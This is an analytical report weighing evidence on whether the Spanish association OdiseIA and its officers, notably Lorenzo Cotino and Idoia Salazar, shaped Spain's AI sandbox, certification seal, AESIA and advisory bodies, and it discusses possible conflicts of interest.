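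It remains unclear whether any of the other 39 belonged to OdiseIA. Checking the association's membership lists could settle this, but membership alone would be weak evidence of influence. An adviser may belong to several organisations without representing any of them, and the confidentiality rules make it difficult to trace a change in a guide to a particular person.

SEDIA appointed the advisers by resolution in June 2025, about two months after choosing the participants and six months before AESIA published the guides. The advisers could therefore have helped improve the guides, but as a group they had no part in writing the decree, designing the call or selecting the companies. Someone from OdiseIA could have helped with that earlier work in 2023 or 2024 without appearing on the June 2025 list.

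## Appointments and public statements: the roles of OdiseIA's members

### Lorenzo Cotino

At least one of OdiseIA's officers advised the government while it was preparing the sandbox. Lorenzo Cotino, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Valencia, became OdiseIA's director of privacy in 2020. In February 2025 the government appointed him president of the AEPD, the data protection agency. According to the AEPD's *Lorenzo Cotino Hueso and Francisco Pérez Bes, appointed president and deputy* (2025), he had consulted for the administration on compliance with the AI Act and on preparing a sandbox in Spain. The agency probably took this from his CV, but it published the statement as its own.

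The capacity in which Cotino did the work is less clear. The AEPD wrote that he had done similar work for companies under their agreements with the University of Valencia. It did not describe the arrangement with the government, and it mentioned OdiseIA in a separate sentence. On 19 February, Cotino also spoke of contracts through the university when he appeared before the justice committee of the Congreso de los Diputados (2025), the lower house of parliament.

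The university is therefore the most likely channel, but OdiseIA is also possible. The seal tender also mentioned "experimentation environments", and Cotino was an obvious person to work on them. He coordinated all of OdiseIA's work on regulation, according to the Universitat de València's *Reseñas de Lorenzo Cotino Hueso*, a set of biographical notes from about 2022. His contract or invoices would show who paid him.

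Cotino told the committee that he had worked on AI with SEDIA for more than seven years, trying to implement the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act only in April 2021, so the seven years presumably cover his work on AI in general, not just the Act. If his contact with the ministry began in 2018, it predates OdiseIA, and officials did not first find him through the association.

It is also unclear whether he left OdiseIA when he joined the AEPD. At the hearing he spoke in the present tense about his role in "the most important association on the impact of artificial intelligence", where he coordinated and directed projects. He did not name the association, but the description fits OdiseIA. A week later the AEPD wrote that he "has been" OdiseIA's director of privacy since 2020, and did not mention a resignation. Keeping the post would be awkward because the AEPD supervises how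 AI systems use personal data and is one of the authorities involved in the sandbox.

Cotino's appointment is weak evidence of OdiseIA's influence. Almost a dozen people applied. The assessors were a Supreme Court judge, a state lawyer, a data protection expert, the Basque data protection authority and two representatives of the justice ministry. They preferred Cotino, and the justice committee ratified the choice by an absolute majority. He had taught for almost thirty years and served as a substitute judge for nineteen, so OdiseIA was a small part of his CV.

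However, he now has considerable influence over Spanish AI policy as an individual. His five-year term is renewable. He told the committee that the AEPD would probably supervise facial recognition and the use of AI in policing and at borders.

### Idoia Salazar's biographies

OdiseIA's president, Idoia Salazar, has claimed a part in all three of the government's practical projects: the sandbox, the national AI seal and AESIA. The claims appear in short biographies that accompany her talks and articles. The World Economic Forum's *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia* describes her as "currently working" on the sandbox with the Spanish government, and on the design of the seal and AESIA. Almost the same text appears in Tech Show Madrid's *Idoia Salazar* and in DES's *Idoia Salazar*, a speaker profile for a 2025 technology fair in Málaga. A biography in MIT Sloan Management Review mentions the sandbox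 and Spain's "AI certification initiative", but not AESIA. Of the three projects, the DES profile for June 2026 mentions only the sandbox.

| Biography | Sandbox | Seal | AESIA | Raight.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, undated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tech Show Madrid, undated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIT Sloan Management Review, undated | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DES, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
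| DES, June 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |

Speakers usually supply their own biographies, and organisers seldom check them. The five biographies should therefore count as one source, and each claim in them needs support from another source.

OdiseIA's contract supports the claim about the seal. The dates also fit. The work was due to end in 2025, so Salazar could still have been doing it in June of that year, but probably not a year later. The award does not show what she did herself and what her colleagues or Deloitte did.

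Her claim about the sandbox is plausible but unconfirmed. Cotino's consulting shows that the government took advice from within OdiseIA's leadership, and she could have contributed in the same period, but she is not on the list of expert advisers. According to his CV, AESIA's director led the sandbox's design and launch while he worked at SEDIA. Like her, he is describing his own work, and he could have had outside help, but his account places responsibility for the design inside the ministry.

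The 2026 profile for an event on 9–11 June still described Salazar as "currently working" on the sandbox. The closing ceremony took place on 12 June, so that work was about to end, if it had not already ended. At the ceremony, SEDIA's head gave diplomas to the participants and the experts who had accompanied them, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública. A list of the recipients might show whether Salazar was one of them.

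The claim about AESIA is the weakest. By June 2025 the agency had a statute, a director and an office, so nobody was "currently" designing it in the ordinary sense. The official records of its creation credit ministries and civil servants, not Salazar or OdiseIA. She may have given informal advice in 2022 or 2023 and left the sentence unchanged. She may also have meant the voluntary certification that AESIA was to take over, in which case this claim partly repeats the one about the seal.

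The 2026 profile is much shorter than the earlier ones and also omits her university post and her books, so whoever cut it may have been saving space rather than making a correction.

Salazar also co-founded Raight.ai, a company that works on responsible AI projects internationally, and was its co-chief executive according to the 2025 profile. At CEU San Pablo University she directs the "ENIA International Public Chair" in generative AI. The chair is named after the national strategy, which suggests a further link with the government, though through her university.

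### OdiseIA's members on official bodies

The AI Advisory Council, created in 2020, is the oldest of the relevant bodies. Its founding order (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2020) named the minister as chair and the head of SEDIA as vice-chair, and provided for 10 to 20 expert members. The council was to assess comments on ENIA, propose changes for later versions, and advise on AI's impact on industry, public administration and society. A seat would have given a member of OdiseIA a direct way to influence the strategy.

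DaSCI (2020), an Andalusian research institute for data science, announced that its director, Francisco Herrera, had joined the artificial intelligence advisory council. *Researcher Carme Torras, member of the new artificial intelligence advisory council* (2020), from the research centre CIT UPC, announced that the roboticist had joined too. Neither announcement mentions OdiseIA. The council had as many as twenty members, so two names are too few to rule out OdiseIA's presence on it. The full list would be one of the more useful documents for judging the association's part in ENIA.

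SEDIA announced the members of AESIA's governing council in December 2023, and ESMARTCITY published their names. Carme Artigas, then head of SEDIA, chaired the council. Six members were officials: Agustina Piedrabuena, Aleida Alcaide, Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, Carlos Escudero, Carmen García Roger and María Jesús García Martín. The expert's seat went to Nuria Oliver, who directs ELLIS Alicante, a foundation for research on responsible AI.

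Oliver took part in OdiseIA's event on its plans for 2020, but that does not make her a member or representative of the organisation, and the government already knew her from its 2017 expert group. Two advisory bodies selected her for AESIA. The minister chaired one, the AI Advisory Council, and SEDIA determined the composition of the other, a commission on digitalisation, in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 22 de noviembre de 2020* (2020). The ministry therefore had a large say in selecting the expert who represents the AI community.

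Casadomo (2025), a Spanish trade news site, reported that the council still had an AI expert in February 2025 but did not name the person. If Oliver had left by then, her replacement could have been someone closer to OdiseIA, though nothing suggests this.

AESIA's Ideas Laboratory, a forum for discussing the social effects of AI, is closer to OdiseIA's subject. It chose four topics for its first year. In April 2026, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública announced that the laboratory would study the first, AI's impact on the image and dignity of women, with the Instituto de las Mujeres, a public body for women's equality.

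OdiseIA has no representative on the laboratory's advisory committee, La Moncloa's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA*, although it would have been a natural candidate. Apart from the laboratory's management and a permanent observer, the committee has 27 members: nine academics, six from public bodies, five from business associations and seven from trade unions, think tanks and civil society. The consumer federation CECU, an association of internet users and the Fundación Hermes all have seats, so the government was willing to include associations but chose ones other than OdiseIA.

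Two committee members have links to OdiseIA. Cotino represents the AEPD, and Asunción Gómez Pérez, very probably the professor who sat on OdiseIA's first board, is one of the academics. Neither represents OdiseIA on the committee, and both have strong credentials of their own.

The same few people appear on several of these bodies. Herrera and Torras were on the 2020 council and are on the 2026 committee. Gómez was very probably in the 2017 group, among the sandbox's advisers and on the committee. The government seems to choose repeatedly from a small pool of senior AI specialists in Spain, and OdiseIA drew some of its founders from the same pool. One would therefore expect some overlap between the association and official bodies even if the association had no influence.

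### Positions on regulation

OdiseIA's recent public statements are mostly too general to match with later government decisions, which makes its influence harder to trace. In October 2026 it launched OdiseIA4Human, which OdiseIA (2026) calls an international movement, together with OdiseIA4Good, an organisation it describes as the "evolution" of OdiseIA. The central idea is "human–human alignment", meaning that people should agree on which values to protect and what limits to set before they ask AI to follow their values. OdiseIA also wants ethics, responsibility and human oversight built into the technology from the design stage, and "less paralysing fear".

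The launch announcement includes plans for a report on AI and work, a competition to invent new professions, a summit in February 2027 and an international community. It contains no proposals on regulators' powers, penalties or companies' duties, so a government could accept all of it without changing a law.

In her interviews that autumn, Salazar was similarly both enthusiastic and cautious about AI. Casado (2026), in *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA*, reported her view that the world cannot tackle problems such as climate change and health crises without the best technologies. In December she warned people not to mistake a chatbot's simulated affection for real emotion, according to Baena (2026), in *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA*. Her first point is an argument against holding AI back, and her second could support rules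 on AI companions, but neither is a position on Spanish legislation.

The bill on the good use and governance of AI gave OdiseIA an obvious occasion to take a public position. On 8 June 2026 the governing board of Congress sent the bill to the committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation, according to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). Other associations took positions on it. AEDAF, which represents tax advisers, published proposed amendments and objected that the bill would let the tax authorities keep their algorithms opaque. No comparable proposal from OdiseIA has been found, although it may have sent comments privately or published them without attracting much attention.

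No statement by OdiseIA on AESIA's independence is known, but Cotino addressed the question at his hearing. A member of the conservative Partido Popular asked whether Spain had been right to create an AI agency so early, and called AESIA a "shell". Cotino defended the early start, but said that the law guaranteed independence for data protection and not for AI supervision. He suggested that Spain consider rules to guarantee the independence of AI supervision, since it also affects fundamental rights.

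The criticism was well founded, given the ministry's control over AESIA's presidency and council. But Cotino made it as a candidate for the AEPD, not on behalf of OdiseIA. The AEPD also stood to gain from the argument, because it already had the independence AESIA lacked and the two agencies would have to divide powers.

### The public route: IA Ciudadana

IA Ciudadana, the coalition involved in the campaign of open letters on public bodies' algorithms, acted more publicly than OdiseIA and made more confrontational demands. It obtained SEDIA's promise of an observatory of algorithms and sought a seat there. In its comments on the planned sandbox, CECU (2023) recalled the coalition's concern that AI could encourage mass surveillance and worsen inequality and imbalances of power. It argued that without safeguards and checks by civil society, AI could seriously threaten fundamental rights and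 democracy.

This approach makes influence easier to measure, because one can compare what the groups asked for with what the government did. The results are modest by that measure, since there is no evidence that the observatory ever opened. CECU did get its seat on the Ideas Laboratory's committee in 2026, but the committee only advises, and CECU may have been chosen because it represents consumers rather than because of the letters.

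OdiseIA's contract gave it more practical work on policy than IA Ciudadana appears to have got from the letters, but within limits the ministry had set. A contractor can shape details that a group writing open letters has no control over, such as how a seal measures discrimination. But it is badly placed to argue, as such a group can, that the government should have a binding rule instead of a seal.

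The routes also create different incentives. CECU published its comments on the sandbox in May 2023, when OdiseIA's joint venture was waiting for the result of its bid. A bidder has a reason to avoid public quarrels with the ministry. OdiseIA's known statements contain little criticism of the government, which could be partly due to this incentive or to a sincere preference for cooperation, part of the association's purpose from the start.

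### Conflicts of interest

OdiseIA advises on AI policy, has worked for the ministry under contract, and brings together companies that the policy affects. Its co-founder and vice-president Richard Benjamins was at the same time chief AI and data strategist at Telefónica, according to *Board member*, a profile on the website of the environmental disclosure organisation CDP. Telefónica could have an interest in a seal that its systems would easily obtain. An association with such members might propose lenient criteria, even if nobody intended to favour a particular company.

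Raight.ai raises a related problem. A firm that advises on responsible AI can earn money by helping clients qualify for a seal. If one of its founders also helps to draft the criteria, the firm may learn them before its competitors do, and it benefits if the criteria are so complicated that companies need advice. However, nothing indicates that Raight.ai sold services connected with the seal or the sandbox, or that Salazar used her position to help it.

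Deloitte has a similar interest, since it sells consultancy to companies. It remains linked to OdiseIA through the GENIA awards, which Deloitte runs with Salazar's university chair and which OdiseIA is incorporating into OdiseIA4Human.

There are still good reasons to involve such people, since few specialists understand both the technology and the law, and many of them work for or advise companies. Criteria that no company had tested could prove impossible to meet. The seal was also voluntary, and the ministry had the final decision on it. The conflict would be more serious if OdiseIA had drafted binding rules or decided which companies complied, and there is no evidence that it did either.

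The government set a stricter independence rule for its International Advisory Council on AI than for the sandbox's expert advisers. It excluded from the council anyone who provided services to the digital ministry or had a contract with it at the time of appointment, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2024). The sandbox's advisers had to be independent only of the participating companies. The council's rule would have excluded a specialist with a personal contract for the seal, but it is less clear whether the rule would have excluded a member of OdiseIA if the association held the contract.

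It is unclear whether anyone has publicly criticised OdiseIA over these ties, and no response from the association is known. Cotino's hearing was an opportunity to raise the matter, since he had mentioned both his consulting and his projects at an AI association, but none of the parliamentary groups asked him about either. The risk would be easier to judge if OdiseIA published a list of its corporate members and what they pay, and had a rule on when its officers must withdraw from a project.
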